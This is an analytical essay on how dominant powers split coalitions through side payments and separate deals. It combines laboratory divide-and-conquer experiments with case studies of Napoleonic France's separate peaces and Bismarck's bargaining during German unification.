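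The two experiments hid different information from the members. In Landeo and Spier's experiment, the members answered at the same time without seeing each other's offers, so neither could tell whether the leader had bought off the other. In Boone and colleagues' sequential game, the second member always learned whether the first had accepted, and secrecy hid only the size of the offer. A leader has little to lose from hiding the amount if everyone can see that the offer was accepted.

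The order of play may explain why hiding the price seemed to help in the 2009 sessions, where every student played the uniform version first and then one of the others. Boone and colleagues suggest that members got used to the fairly good results of the uniform version and held out for similar ones later, so sequential offers alone did not divide them. When they ran the experiment again with students who played only one version, sequential offers broke more coalitions whether or not the price was secret. The difference between 81 percent with public prices and 74 percent with hidden ones was not significant. They say that these results supersede the earlier ones, although Landeo's survey still reports the earlier finding.

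The evidence that secrecy harms a leader who makes both offers at once is also weaker than it looks. When Boone and colleagues tested secret simultaneous offers, the failure rate did not change significantly, and leaders paid less per success than with uniform offers. The researchers describe these results as very similar to Landeo and Spier's, which is hard to reconcile with the conclusion that secrecy weakens the leader.

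A 2001 experiment by Martin, Normann and Snyder, which Landeo describes, provides better support. A manufacturer offered contracts to two competing retailers, each of which would pay less if it feared that the manufacturer would also supply its rival generously. When the contracts were public, the firms' combined profit came close to a monopoly's because each retailer could see that the manufacturer was restricting supply. The manufacturer had trouble committing to restrict supply when the contracts were secret. Retailers also interpreted unexpected offers differently. Some acted as if their rival had received the same offer, a belief that Miklós-Thal and Shaffer consider unrealistic.

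### Paying one member to accept harm to another

So far the leader has paid members from its own funds. In the game that Cason and Mui study, it pays one member with what it takes from the other. Here are the payoffs when the leader chooses A as the victim and B as the beneficiary.

| | Leader | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| The leader exploits nobody | 6 | 8 | 8 |
| The leader exploits A and nobody resists | 8 | 2 | 9 |
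| The leader exploits A and both resist | 0 | 7 | 7 |
| The leader exploits both and nobody resists | 12 | 2 | 2 |

Resistance works only if both members join in, and a member who resists alone loses 1 point. B gets 9 by staying out and 7 by helping A, so if the game is played once and B cares only about its own earnings, B won't resist. A can foresee this and doesn't resist either. The leader has bought B's consent for 1 point, while A has lost 6.

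The data cover 522 students at Purdue University in the United States and Monash University in Australia. Some leaders began by trying to exploit both members, which gives A and B the same reason to resist. In the first ten rounds, the members jointly defeated 69 percent of these attempts. Leaders soon stopped making them, and after that about 95 percent of exploitation targeted a single member. Members jointly resisted this far less often, as the results from round 21 onwards show. The first figure in each pair is for members who could not exchange messages, and the second is for members who could.

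| How long the same three people played together | Students | Rounds in which the leader exploited someone | Joint resistance to single-victim exploitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| One round | 72 / 72 | 93% / 75% | 7% / 15% |
| 8 rounds | 54 / 54 | 80% / 60% | 8% / 16% |
| A random time, 8 rounds on average | 54 / 54 | 88% / 53% | 10% / 27% |
| 50 rounds | 54 / 54 | 67% / 44% | 14% / 22% |

Among people who played together for 50 rounds and could send messages, joint resistance ranged from 0 percent in one session to 89 percent in another, so small differences between the row averages mean little.

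The messages were private, non-binding statements of whether a member intended to resist. The beneficiary's message mattered most, because everyone already knew that the victim would like to resist. Among people who met for one round, joint resistance followed 1 percent of the time when only the victim announced an intention to resist, and 48 percent of the time when both did.

Free conversation produced much more joint resistance than a yes-or-no signal. Cason and Mui (2015), in *Rich Communication, Social Motivations, and Coordinated Resistance against Divide-and-Conquer*, found that letting members write whatever they liked raised joint resistance from 15 to 58 percent. Privacy also matters. Cason and Mui (2007), in *Communication and coordination in the laboratory collective resistance game*, found that members wrote different messages when the leader could read them, and that leaders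 used what they read to choose a victim.

Playing together for longer helped less than one might expect, because the leader can remember who resisted. In eight-round games where exploitation persisted, leaders usually made a beneficiary who had resisted in the first round their next victim. They did so in 8 of the 9 games where only the beneficiary had resisted, and in 10 of the 13 where both members had.

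Cason and Mui tested whether fear of this retaliation was holding beneficiaries back by having another 54 students play the eight-round game without messages and reshuffling the members' labels every round. The members stayed together, but the leader could no longer tell which of them had resisted. Beneficiaries resisted 30 percent of the time instead of 13 percent, and joint resistance rose from 8 to 25 percent. That was a bigger improvement than private messages produced in the same game.

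Resistance could still help those who took the risk. Thirty of the eight-round games began with some exploitation but ended with the leader mostly leaving both members alone. In 26 of those games, a beneficiary had resisted earlier.

To explain why some beneficiaries resist, Cason and Mui assume that some people dislike the leader's conduct enough to give up money to stop it. Joint resistance takes 2 points from the beneficiary and 8 from the leader, and gives the victim 5. But even a beneficiary willing to accept that loss will not resist if the victim seems unlikely to, and the victim cannot know whether the beneficiary is willing. A private message lets the beneficiary tell the victim without alerting the leader. A leader can therefore prevent some coalitions from forming just by making it unsafe to talk, even if many of the potential members would make sacrifices for each other.

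### From students to states and firms

The differences between versions of a game probably carry over to states and firms better than the percentages do. Making offers in turn helps a leader because the leader can respond to a refusal, and this applies to governments as well as students. But there is no reason to expect a leader outside the laboratory to succeed 81 percent of the time.

The stakes were tiny. The 335 points that a coalition member in the Copenhagen experiment lost when the coalition failed were worth about 90 euro cents, and refusing an offer of 35 points cost at most 9 cents. Landeo cites a review by Falk and Heckman, which found that raising the stakes had mixed effects that seemed to depend on the experiment. A government might find it harder than a student to turn down a low offer out of resentment, which would make real coalitions cheaper to break than the ones in the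 laboratory.

Resisting alone also did players little harm in these experiments. A victim who did so in Cason and Mui's game earned 1 point instead of 2, and a player in Copenhagen who alone refused an offer lost only the payment offered. A state that resists a great power alone can lose its territory or its independence, so fear of desertion probably divides real coalitions more than it did those in the laboratory.

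The use of students may matter less. Landeo cites evidence that undergraduates and other people behave similarly in experiments this abstract. States and firms also make decisions in groups, and *Individual versus Group Play in the Repeated Coordinated Resistance Game* (Cason and Mui, 2015) replaced each player with a group. Leaders exploited members and members resisted at the same rates as when individuals played, and communication again helped. However, these groups did not have to answer to voters or shareholders, who might object to accepting a bribe or to the losses from refusing one.

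The coalitions had only two members, which is a bigger limitation. One acceptance defeats such a coalition, so the results give little guidance about a leader that must detach several members. They do cast doubt on whether a leader could defeat a coalition of 100 without paying anyone. That would require each member to think several refusals ahead, and the Copenhagen students wanted to be paid even when they had to think only one refusal ahead.

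All these players could also rely on the experimenters to enforce the payments, and they knew what the leader stood to gain. Members of real coalitions often have no one to enforce the payments and, like the bystander in Che and colleagues' model, have to guess at the dominant power's aims.

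## France's separate peaces with its enemies, 1795–1814

Revolutionary and then Napoleonic France fought a series of European coalitions between 1792 and 1815. Britain organised most of them and helped pay for them, while Austria, Russia and sometimes Prussia did most of the fighting on land. Until 1812, France got these powers out of the war one at a time through separate deals.

| Who made the deal | Military position | What they got | What they gave up |
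|---|---|---|---|
| Prussia, at Basel, April 1795 | France had overrun the Dutch Republic and the Rhineland | Neutrality for northern Germany and a promise of land elsewhere | Its lands west of the Rhine |
| Spain, at Basel, July 1795 | French troops were in northern Spain | The return of that territory | Its part of the island of Hispaniola |
| Austria, at Campo Formio, October 1797 | Napoleon had marched into Austria | Venice and much of its territory | Belgium and Lombardy |
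| Prussia, at Schönbrunn, December 1805 | Undefeated, but Austria and Russia had just lost at Austerlitz | Hanover | Ansbach, Cleves and Neuchâtel |
| Austria, at Pressburg, December 1805 | French troops held Vienna | Salzburg | Venetia, Tyrol and other lands, and 40 million francs |
| German princes, in the Confederation of the Rhine, July 1806 | A French army was living in Germany | The lands of smaller neighbours | 63,000 soldiers for France's wars |
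| Russia, at Tilsit, July 1807 | Its army had lost at Friedland | A district of Prussian Poland | Its alliance with Britain |

France rarely gave its enemies anything of its own in exchange for peace. Venice had been an independent republic, Hanover belonged to the king of Britain, and Russia's share of Poland came from Russia's ally, Prussia. Similarly, the leaders in Cason and Mui's experiment paid one member with what they took from another.

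France gave better terms to states that could still fight. Austria lost the war of 1797 but still had an army in the field, and it received Venice. After Austerlitz it received only Salzburg, and lost nearly 3 million subjects and a sixth of its revenue.

### Talks before and after Austerlitz

In 1805 Britain, Russia, Austria and Sweden formed the Third Coalition. Britain promised its continental allies £1.25 million a year for every 100,000 men they fielded.

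France secured an alliance with Bavaria before the fighting began. According to *The Third Coalition*, an older narrative history of the war, an earlier reorganisation of Germany had given Bavaria a quarter of a million more people and a richer, more compact territory, and its ruler hoped for further gains. He preferred to stay neutral, but Napoleon would not allow it, and the Bavarian ruler signed the alliance on 24 August. Württemberg, Baden and Hesse-Darmstadt soon followed, out of the same mixture of hope and fear.

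Napoleon then captured about 50,000 Austrians around Ulm and occupied Vienna, but by late November he was in danger. He had about 40,000 men with him at Brünn, facing nearly 90,000 Russians and Austrians. Reinforcements would more than double the allied force by mid-December, and Prussia had promised to send 180,000 men if he refused its peace terms.

Napoleon used negotiations to keep these enemies apart. When the Prussian envoy, Haugwitz, arrived with the terms, Napoleon delayed him for two days to keep him from meeting the Austrian negotiator. He then sent both men to Vienna, where his foreign minister, Talleyrand, kept them talking. He also suggested to an aide of Tsar Alexander I that Russia might annex Moldavia, then Ottoman territory, but the aide turned this down. The talks did not take anyone out of the war, but Prussia had still not entered it on 2 December, when the allies attacked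 at Austerlitz and lost about 26,000 men.

After the battle, Haugwitz suppressed his ultimatum. Napoleon told him that Austria wanted an alliance and was asking for Hanover for one of its archdukes, and the next day Haugwitz signed a treaty that gave Hanover to Prussia. Austria's negotiators, who now had no hope of Prussian help, signed at Pressburg eleven days later. Napoleon had excluded every power except Bavaria from those talks. As in the model of sequential offers, each signature weakened the next state's position, though Austria had little left to bargain with anyway.

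The German princes kept their rewards longer than most. Those who joined the Confederation of the Rhine in 1806 absorbed many smaller states, including some that had looked to Austria for protection, and needed Napoleon's support to keep what they had taken. He had already reminded the south German rulers that they owed their new lands and titles to their place in the French system.

### The double promise of Hanover

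In 1803 French troops occupied Hanover, a German state ruled by George III of Britain, which put them in the middle of Prussia's scattered territories. Britain responded with a blockade of the mouth of the Elbe, which hurt Prussian trade. Napoleon told the Austrian ambassador that year that he could secure Prussia whenever he liked by giving it "a bone to gnaw".

On 8 August 1805 the French ambassador in Berlin offered Prussia Hanover in return for an alliance. Under the offer, France would make the transfer an essential condition of any peace with Britain. Hardenberg, one of Prussia's two leading ministers for foreign affairs, wanted to accept. King Frederick William III preferred to stay neutral and had already said that he would fight only if attacked, so the offer was not the reason for his neutrality in the opening weeks of the war.

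Napoleon then nearly brought Prussia into the war against him through carelessness. On 3 October one of his corps marched through Ansbach, a Prussian possession, because going around it would have taken a few more days. The furious king let Russian troops cross his territory, and on 3 November he agreed at Potsdam to present Napoleon with peace terms and to fight if Napoleon rejected them.

Prussia wanted Hanover from the coalition too. Alexander promised to help it get Hanover, but the British prime minister, William Pitt, refused. According to the military history site Weapons and Warfare, Pitt feared that losing Hanover would bring back George III's mental illness and lead to a regency, and that the regent might appoint a government willing to compromise with Napoleon. Pitt threatened to cancel all the promised subsidies unless his allies respected Hanover's independence. Britain instead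 offered Prussia £2.5 million for an army of 200,000 men, and proposed giving it land west of the Rhine that the allies had yet to conquer. The coalition could not offer Hanover as freely as Napoleon could, because it belonged to George III, who was Napoleon's enemy and whose government was paying for the coalition's war.

When Haugwitz brought the December treaty home, his government tried to soften it. It proposed that Prussia occupy Hanover without annexing it, keep Ansbach and join only a defensive alliance. Expecting Napoleon to agree, the government put most of its army on a peace footing at the end of January. He rejected the changes and set harsher terms, which required Prussia to annex Hanover at once and close the Elbe, Weser and Ems to British trade. With its army standing down, Prussia ratified the new treaty on 24 February 1806. It had given up much of its bargaining power before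 the deal was final, which is an example of the commitment problem.

Britain blockaded Prussia's ports and seized several hundred of its ships. Another Weapons and Warfare article, *Prussian Guard sharpen swords on the steps of the French embassy*, points out that Prussia would also lose British subsidies it might need one day if it took Hanover. According to Hansard, Parliament's official record, George III told Parliament in April that he had no quarrel with Prussia except the one its hostile acts had just created. The side payment had therefore also turned the country most likely to subsidize Prussia against it.

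Even before he signed the new treaty with Prussia, Napoleon considered using Hanover to make peace with Britain. According to *The Third Coalition*, he wrote to Talleyrand on 4 February 1806 that if Charles James Fox, who favoured peace, had become foreign secretary, France could cede Hanover to Prussia only as part of a wider settlement. When Fox made no immediate approach, Napoleon signed with Prussia. In June, Talleyrand told Lord Yarmouth, a friend of Fox, that Hanover "should make no difficulty". A draft treaty at the end of July proposed returning Hanover to George III and compensating Prussia elsewhere for the lands it had given up in exchange.

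The two promises depended on Britain and Prussia not comparing them. But both countries had envoys in Paris, and Yarmouth, the British envoy, told the Prussian ambassador what France had promised Britain. The news reached Berlin on 6 August, when Napoleon was claiming credit there for refusing to rob Prussia to make peace with Britain. In Miklós-Thal and Shaffer's model, a leader who deals in private is likewise tempted to worsen one member's terms to win over another.

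Three days later, Frederick William mobilised part of his army, though he did not yet intend to declare war. He had other grievances. Napoleon's brother-in-law Murat had taken several districts from Prussia. Napoleon had also invited the king to form a confederation in northern Germany, then secretly prompted the states the king approached to refuse. There were rumours that Prussia's Polish provinces would go to Russia and Pomerania to Sweden, and the news about Hanover must have made them easier to believe. All this convinced the king that Napoleon meant either to force a war on him or to leave him unable to resist.

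In late August 1806, on Napoleon's orders, a military court had a bookseller shot for circulating an anti-French pamphlet, and popular anger in Berlin became hard to control. By early October Prussia was at war. Hanover was one cause among several, but it gave Prussia direct evidence that Napoleon would trade away what he had promised.

Prussia had made incompatible promises too. Soon after ratifying an alliance that could oblige it to fight Russia, it secretly assured the tsar that it would not join an attack on him. This pact brought little help when war came. Weapons and Warfare describes Prussia as entirely alone, with no plans for military cooperation with Russia and no contact with Britain. On 14 October the French routed the Prussian armies at Jena and Auerstedt. Napoleon had lost an ally through his double promise, but Prussia had already alienated most of its friends by accepting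 Hanover.

### From Jena to Tilsit

After Jena, Napoleon rewarded Saxony, which had fought beside Prussia, and dispossessed the Elector of Hesse, who had declared himself neutral. He let captured Saxons go home if they swore never to fight him again. The Elector of Saxony recalled his troops, while the king of Prussia was himself seeking peace without regard to Saxony. In December the Elector of Saxony joined the Confederation of the Rhine and became a king. The treaty required him to supply 20,000 soldiers, but Napoleon asked for only 6,000 in that campaign. Napoleon took Hesse because he wanted its land for a new kingdom and resented its Elector's attempts to stay on good terms with both sides.

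Napoleon's dealings with Russia roughly show what he could achieve with and without a victory. In 1806 Fox would negotiate only together with Russia, while Napoleon insisted on separate talks. Hoping to settle with Britain first, Napoleon had the Russian envoy, Oubril, delayed on the road to Paris. When that failed, Talleyrand turned to Oubril, who was willing to keep secrets from his British colleague. Oubril also knew that the tsar wanted to spare Austria another war, and the French were threatening one over an Adriatic port held by Russian troops. He signed a treaty on 20 July.

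In 1806 Talleyrand persuaded Russia's envoy to sign a peace treaty, and Napoleon hoped this would force Britain to sign as well. But the treaty leaked and caused indignation in London, and Tsar Alexander refused to ratify it. A year later, his defeat at Friedland led him to make a much broader agreement at Tilsit. Russia became France's ally, and Prussia lost about half of its territory.

### Did France divide its enemies?

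Rosecrance and Lo (1996), in *Balancing, Stability, and War*, argue that European states did not unite against Napoleon as they later did against the Soviet Union. They draw on the historian Paul Schroeder, who found that threatened states often joined the stronger side or tried to stay out of the fighting. Whiteneck (2001), in *Long-term bandwagoning and short-term balancing*, reports that Rosecrance and Lo attribute this to Napoleon's mixture of side payments and threats. He argues instead that most states fought until they lost, then signed whatever France demanded, and rejoined the coalition as soon as they could.

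Whiteneck's view fits Austria in 1805 and Russia in 1807 well, but Prussia and Bavaria less well. His list of departures from the coalitions dates Prussia's first exit to 1793 instead of 1795, and omits the treaty of December 1805, in which an undefeated Prussia accepted Hanover. He also treats the south German states as conquests that followed Austerlitz, although Bavaria had signed an alliance with France more than three months before the battle. Still, side payments alone don't explain either state's choice. Bavaria had wanted to stay neutral, and Prussia's envoy, Haugwitz, signed only after France had beaten the Austrians and Russians.

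The allies also caused much of the division themselves. Schroeder interprets Prussia's agreement at Potsdam as a retreat from joining the coalition. The agreement allowed four weeks for negotiation, and Haugwitz delayed his departure by eight days while the French were winning in Germany. Schroeder also attributes Russia's exit in 1800 largely to Tsar Paul's "violent and erratic impulses". Whiteneck himself blames the collapse of that coalition partly on a dispute between Austria, Prussia and Russia over Poland.

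The allies were no better coordinated in 1805. The Austrians advanced without waiting for the Russians, who set out ten days late, and the Swedes would not move unless Prussia did. According to Weapons and Warfare, the Russian foreign minister, Czartoryski, welcomed Prussia's refusal to join because he hoped for a war against Prussia that would let Alexander become king of a restored Poland.

These explanations are largely compatible. Old rivalries explain why Prussia stayed out for so long, and French victories explain most of the agreements Austria and Russia signed. Bargaining mattered most with the smaller German states and with Prussia in December 1805, when Napoleon could combine his offers with threats.

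### Why the allies held together in 1813–14

Napoleon lost most of his army in Russia in 1812. Prussia and Austria joined Russia against him the following year, and this time he could not split the major powers.

Whiteneck argues that British leadership determined whether continental states joined coalitions against France. In his simple game, France does best by threatening a continental state whatever that state does. The threatened state prefers to stay out of the coalition if Britain is doing little, but prefers to join if Britain is sending money and troops. Whiteneck assumes these preferences, and they do not explain why Prussia took Hanover in 1805, when Britain was offering both money and troops.

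Britain's subsidies rose from £9.5 million in 1793–1802 to £23.25 million in 1803–1812. They could keep an army in the field, but for much of that time they were too small to outweigh the cost of a war, and they could not compensate a state for losing its capital. In 1804 Archduke Charles of Austria expected British money to cover no more than a quarter of his country's spending in a new war.

By 1813 a separate peace with Napoleon had also become less attractive, because Spain, Prussia and Russia had learned that signing a treaty with him did not make them safe from him. Spain agreed in 1807 to partition Portugal with him, and within a year he had put his brother on the Spanish throne. Prussia made peace at Tilsit and then had to pay a large indemnity, cap its army at 42,000 men and send troops on the march to Moscow. Russia became his ally at Tilsit, and he invaded it five years later.

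Still, distrust did not rule out a deal. The Austrian emperor, whose daughter was married to Napoleon, remained open to a compromise in 1813. But City Journal's review of Charles Esdaile's *Napoleon's Wars* recounts that Napoleon rejected anything short of hegemony and told the Austrian foreign minister, Metternich, that he would repeat his earlier victories. In November the allies offered to let France keep its "natural borders" on the Rhine, the Alps and the Pyrenees. Napoleon hesitated, and by the time he accepted in December, the allies wanted to push France back to its borders of 1791. So the method failed partly because Napoleon would not make enough concessions while a deal was still available.

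The allies also used separate deals against Napoleon. In October 1813 Bavaria left the Confederation of the Rhine and joined them in return for a guarantee of its sovereignty and territory.

Britain, Austria, Russia and Prussia strengthened their alliance in the Treaty of Chaumont, dated 1 March 1814. Each promised to keep 150,000 men in the field and not to negotiate separately with France or sign any peace or truce without the others' consent. The text in Hansard sets Britain's subsidy for the year at £5 million, shared equally among the other three. That was more than twice the yearly average for 1803–1812, but Britain was paying for more men at a slightly lower rate, about £11 for each of its allies' 450,000 soldiers compared with £12.50 in 1805.

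Britain paid the subsidy in monthly instalments, so an ally that deserted stood to lose the rest. If the allies all made peace together, each would be paid to the end of that month, plus two more months for Austria and Prussia and four for Russia, to bring their troops home. An ally therefore stood to lose less money by making peace jointly than by making it alone.

The treaty also covered the period after the war. For twenty years, if France attacked one of the four allies, each of the others would send 60,000 men. Britain could instead pay £20 a year for each infantryman and £30 for each cavalryman, or £1.3 million for a full contingent. An ally that stayed in the coalition could therefore expect help against a later French attack, while one that made a separate peace would have had to rely on Napoleon's word.

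It is hard to tell how much the ban on separate peace achieved by itself, because none of the allies had to keep the promise while losing. By March 1814 they were already fighting inside France, and Napoleon abdicated within six weeks. Britain had sought the same promise from Prussia in 1805 but failed to get it.

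## Prussia's separate deals on the way to German unification, 1865–1871

Prussia defeated Austria in 1866 and France in 1870–71, and its king became German emperor before the second war ended. Austria, France, Russia and Britain all had reasons to dislike this. Two or three of them together could probably have prevented it, but they never combined. Otto von Bismarck, Prussia's minister-president from 1862, dealt with each separately and appealed to a different interest each time.

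| Who | What they wanted | What Prussia offered | Cost to Prussia | Did Prussia deliver? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Italy, 1866 | Venetia, which Austria held | A joint war against Austria | Little, since it wanted the war anyway | Yes |
| France, 1865–66 | Territory | Vague hints | Nothing | No |
| Austria, 1866 | To remain a great power | A mild peace | Gains it could have demanded | Yes |
| Russia, 1866–71 | A navy on the Black Sea | Support for ending the ban on one | Almost nothing | Yes |
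| Britain, 1870 | An independent Belgium | Evidence of French designs, and a promise to respect Belgium | A secret, and any route through Belgium | Yes |
| Bavaria, 1866–71 | Protection, self-government, and money for its king | An alliance, special rights and secret payments | A weaker central government and about 5.8 million marks | Mostly |

Like Napoleon I, Bismarck made side payments largely with what belonged to others. Venetia was Austrian, the Black Sea ban mattered mainly to Britain and France, and the Bavarian king's money came from the deposed royal house of Hanover.

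### Italy and France

Italy signed an alliance with Prussia on 8 April 1866. According to Weapons and Warfare's *Causes of the Austro-Prussian War (1866)*, Italy had hesitated because Prussia might lose, and it insisted that the war begin within three months. The two governments kept the treaty quiet. Nine days later, a British minister told Parliament that he had no reason to believe a newspaper report about it, according to Hansard.

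Austria could have bought Italy off by giving up Venetia, but it tried too late. On 12 June it promised the province to Napoleon III of France, who in return would work to keep Italy neutral. But Italy had committed itself to Prussia two months earlier, and Napoleon had already guaranteed Italy Venetia whatever happened. Austria therefore had to fight on two fronts. Italy did badly in the war but still got Venetia. Under the October peace treaty, as Osborne explains in an account for Dickinson College, Austria gave the province to France, which passed it on to Italy after a plebiscite.

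Bismarck also needed France to stay out of the war. In October 1865 he visited Napoleon at Biarritz. According to Weapons and Warfare's *Napoleon III Watches*, he assured the emperor that Prussia had not guaranteed Austria's hold on Venetia and that a larger Prussia would be no threat to France. What he said about territory for France is uncertain. Napoleon later told a diplomat that Bismarck had promised him various gains, though never in writing. The French politician Émile Ollivier thought Bismarck had come away with only compliments and vague phrases.

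Napoleon had reason to leave the matter open, since he thought Austria had the stronger army and expected to step in as arbiter at the right moment. He even told an Italian envoy that the alliance with Prussia would be useful. Bismarck did not want to cede territory with German inhabitants. In March 1866 he wrote to his ambassador in Paris that doing so would cut short his national plans.

Prussia then won the decisive battle at Königgrätz, less than three weeks into the war. On 5 August the French ambassador, Benedetti, sent Bismarck a draft treaty that would have given France the Prussian land inside France's 1814 borders and all Bavarian and Hessian land west of the Rhine. Bismarck refused. By his account, which Prussia's envoy in Washington relayed in *Baron Gerolt to Mr. Fish* (1870), Benedetti threatened war. But a Prussian military attaché had reported in March that France could not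 gather a large force on the Rhine, and Napoleon backed down. Fenske (2020) describes how he disowned Benedetti and his foreign minister, who resigned the next day. France later asked for Luxemburg and then Belgium, and got neither.

France could have demanded the most for its neutrality before the war, while Prussia still needed it. Unlike Italy, France did not get a written promise of its reward at that stage.

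### Austria and Russia

Prussia took little from Austria itself. History of War's *Treaty of Prague, 23 August 1866* lists the terms as an indemnity of 40 million thalers, the loss of Venetia and an end to Austrian authority in Germany. Prussia instead annexed Hanover, Electoral Hesse, Nassau and Frankfurt, along with Schleswig and Holstein, the duchies it had been disputing with Austria.

King Wilhelm I also wanted Saxony, Austria's ally, and found it hard to give up, but France insisted that it survive. Bismarck accepted this partly because he expected Saxony to be a useful junior partner, according to German History in Documents and Images' *Negotiations at Nikolsburg (July 26, 1866)*. Bismarck also persuaded the king that Prussia would be better off in future if Austria kept its place in Europe.

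Austria stayed neutral when France and Prussia went to war in 1870. The mild peace of 1866 probably helped, since it left Austria with fewer losses to avenge. But France suffered a major defeat at Sedan only six weeks after declaring war, which left Austria little time or reason to join in.

Russia resented the 1856 treaty that ended the Crimean War, which barred it from keeping a navy on the Black Sea. Britain and France, which had won the war, wanted to keep the ban. Prussia had no coast there. In November 1862, in a remark that the British political strategist Dominic Cummings quotes, Bismarck described the affairs of the Ottoman Empire and its neighbours as an area where Prussia could help friends and harm enemies with little of its own at stake. In 1866 he let Russia know that Prussia had no interest in maintaining the ban. Russia renounced it in the autumn of 1870, while France was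 losing its war with Prussia, and a conference in London accepted this in March 1871.

It is hard to tell how much this favour increased Russian goodwill. Russia already resented Austria for siding against it during the Crimean War, and had stayed neutral in the war of 1866 without any such favour. In *Two Chancellors*, a contemporary history, Klaczko blamed the defeats of Austria and France on the Russian chancellor Gorchakov's "blind devotion" to Bismarck and on Napoleon III's wavering. But Klaczko had worked for the Austrian foreign ministry, so he had a motive to blame people outside Austria.

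### Publishing the French draft

When France turned its attention to Belgium in late August 1866, Benedetti wrote out another draft treaty by hand and left it with Bismarck. According to The Spectator's 1870 summary, Napoleon would accept a union of the south German states with Prussia's new North German Confederation. In return, Prussia would help France acquire Luxemburg, consent to its conquest of Belgium, and fight any power that declared war on France as a result. That power would most likely have been Britain, which had guaranteed Belgium's neutrality in 1839.

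Bismarck kept the draft for almost four years. On 19 July 1870, the day France declared war, his ambassador in London mentioned it to the British government without making much impression. Bismarck had it published in *The Times* on 25 July. He told the ambassador not to be too precise about its date, and an embassy official let the editor believe that it dated from 1869. A proposal that recent would look much more alarming than one from 1866.

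According to Hansard, Benjamin Disraeli, the leader of the opposition, told Parliament the same day that the extinction of Belgium would be a calamity for Europe. Gladstone, the prime minister, said the document was of a kind to cause "astonishment". France replied that the plan had been Bismarck's and that neither side had taken it seriously. Benedetti said he had written it down at Bismarck's dictation. Prussia could show the British ambassador that the draft was in Benedetti's handwriting, but this did not prove whose idea it was. The draft's false date also came into question within two weeks, when a member of Parliament noticed that the official papers placed the draft in both 1867 and 1869.

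A dominant power that reveals one opponent's private proposal gives the other a reason for distrust that later assurances cannot easily remove, but it must also explain why it was discussing the proposal. Bismarck said he had kept the talks secret because the likelihood of war with France depended on how yielding he seemed, which amounted to admitting that he had kept French hopes alive. Other governments could also see that he might reveal anything they put in writing for him. *Ma mission en Prusse par le comte Benedetti*, an article in a German magazine, defended the breach of confidence as self-defence against a country that had declared war.

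Britain did not become Prussia's ally after the disclosure. In August it signed matching treaties with both sides. In the first, reproduced in The London Gazette's *Treaty between Her Majesty and the King of Prussia*, Prussia promised to respect Belgium's neutrality as long as France did, and Britain promised to help defend Belgium if French armies invaded. The treaty with France followed two days later. Britain had shown no sign of joining France, so publishing the draft probably did more to keep British opinion from turning against Prussia than to change British policy. By 6 August, The Spectator was reporting that the question of who wrote the draft was already getting less attention.

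Later that month Prussia also circulated the earlier French draft, which asked for Bavarian and Hessian land. Bavaria and Hesse were by then fighting on Prussia's side.

### Bavaria's alliance and special rights

Bavaria, the largest of the south German states, fought for Austria in 1866 and lost. During the peace negotiations, Bismarck told Bavaria's chief minister that France had asked for Bavaria's land west of the Rhine. That August, Bavaria signed a secret defensive alliance with Prussia. Prussia agreed to defend territory it already wanted to keep from France, and in return it gained the support of the Bavarian army in a future war. King Ludwig II, who liked France and hated war, reluctantly honoured the treaty in 1870.

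After Sedan, Bismarck pressed the southern states to join the North German Confederation. Liebhart (2021), in *Bismarck, König Ludwig II. und das Reich*, writes that he negotiated so skilfully that Bavaria was isolated, since all the others were ready to join at once. In the model of sequential offers, a member in that position signs without getting anything in return. But Bavaria's agreement was especially important to Bismarck because it was the second most powerful German state and he wanted the new empire to look like a free agreement among princes.

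Under the treaty of 23 November 1870, Bavaria kept its own railways, post and telegraphs, its taxes on beer and spirits, its diplomatic missions, and command of its army in peacetime. These concessions left the new central government with less power in Bavaria than elsewhere. Liebhart notes that Bavaria had more rights of its own in Bismarck's empire than it has had in either of the German republics since.

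### The payments to Ludwig II

Bismarck wanted Wilhelm to become German emperor, but Wilhelm had refused the title. Bismarck hoped Wilhelm would accept it from his fellow princes, and did not want a parliament to offer it. Ludwig was the natural person to make the offer because he was the most important of the other princes. He was also short of money because he spent heavily on palaces and theatre.

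| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 31 October 1870 | Ludwig tells his foreign minister, Bray, to obtain 2 million gulden for him |
| 19 November | The Prussian envoy in Munich, Werthern, telegraphs Bismarck that 6 million gulden would please the king if his ministers did not find out |
| 23 November | Bavaria's ministers sign the treaty of union |
| 25 November | Ludwig tells his brother that he has to offer Wilhelm the crown |
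| 27 November | Bismarck meets Ludwig's confidant, Count Holnstein, and drafts the letter |
| 30 November | Ludwig, in bed with toothache, copies and signs it |
| 21 January 1871 | The Bavarian parliament approves the treaties |
| July 1871 | Prussia makes the first payment |

Ludwig received 300,000 marks a year until his death in 1886, or 4.8 million in all, plus a single payment of 1 million, which Liebhart dates to 1885 and Haus der Bayerischen Geschichte's *Gründung des Deutschen Kaiserreichs 1871* (2011) to 1884. Together, these payments came to a little over half of the 6 million gulden (about 10.3 million marks) in Werthern's telegram. Holnstein kept a tenth of the yearly sum as commission. The money came from the Guelph fund, the fortune Prussia had confiscated from Hanover's royal house after annexing the kingdom.

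The historian Katharina Weigand puts Ludwig's yearly income in the mid-1880s at about 5 million marks, of which Prussia supplied 6 percent. Even with this money, he owed nearly 14 million marks by 1885.

Historians still disagree about whether the payments were a bribe. Bismarck's biographer Lothar Gall holds that Prussia had to pay to get the king's final consent. *Negotiating Kaiserdom*, an edited translation of Bismarck's 27 November letter to Ludwig, also calls the money a secret bribe. Rupert Hacker argues that it did not buy Ludwig's agreement to the empire or the emperor, and Hans Rall and Andreas Kraus also deny the connection. Liebhart agrees that the treaties had already settled Bavaria's fate, but thinks that calling the payments a princely thank-you is too charitable. He takes Holnstein's commission as a clear sign that Holnstein had arranged them with Bismarck in November.

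Ludwig had reasons to sign that had nothing to do with money. In the letter to his brother, he called the offer dreadful but politically necessary. His people and army, he wrote, would not tolerate Bavaria staying out, and the crown would lose all its support. Bray had warned him that if he did not make the offer, the other princes or even the parliament of the Confederation would. The British envoy in Munich, whose dispatches appear in *Bavaria Munich*, also saw no safe alternative to accepting the treaties. But Ludwig had been asking for money since October, well before he wrote to his brother.

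Bismarck's money most likely bought Ludwig's quick signature on a letter that Bismarck had drafted, not Bavaria's entry into the empire. If someone else could have offered Wilhelm the imperial title, as the letter did, Ludwig could not demand much for signing. He had also asked for a strip of land to connect the two parts of Bavaria and suggested that the imperial title alternate between his family and Wilhelm's. He got neither. Bismarck gave him only the money, which cost Prussia little and could be kept secret from the other German states.

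The sum Prussia paid the king was also small compared with the Bavarian state's share of the French war indemnity, which was 158 million gulden, more than 45 times as much.

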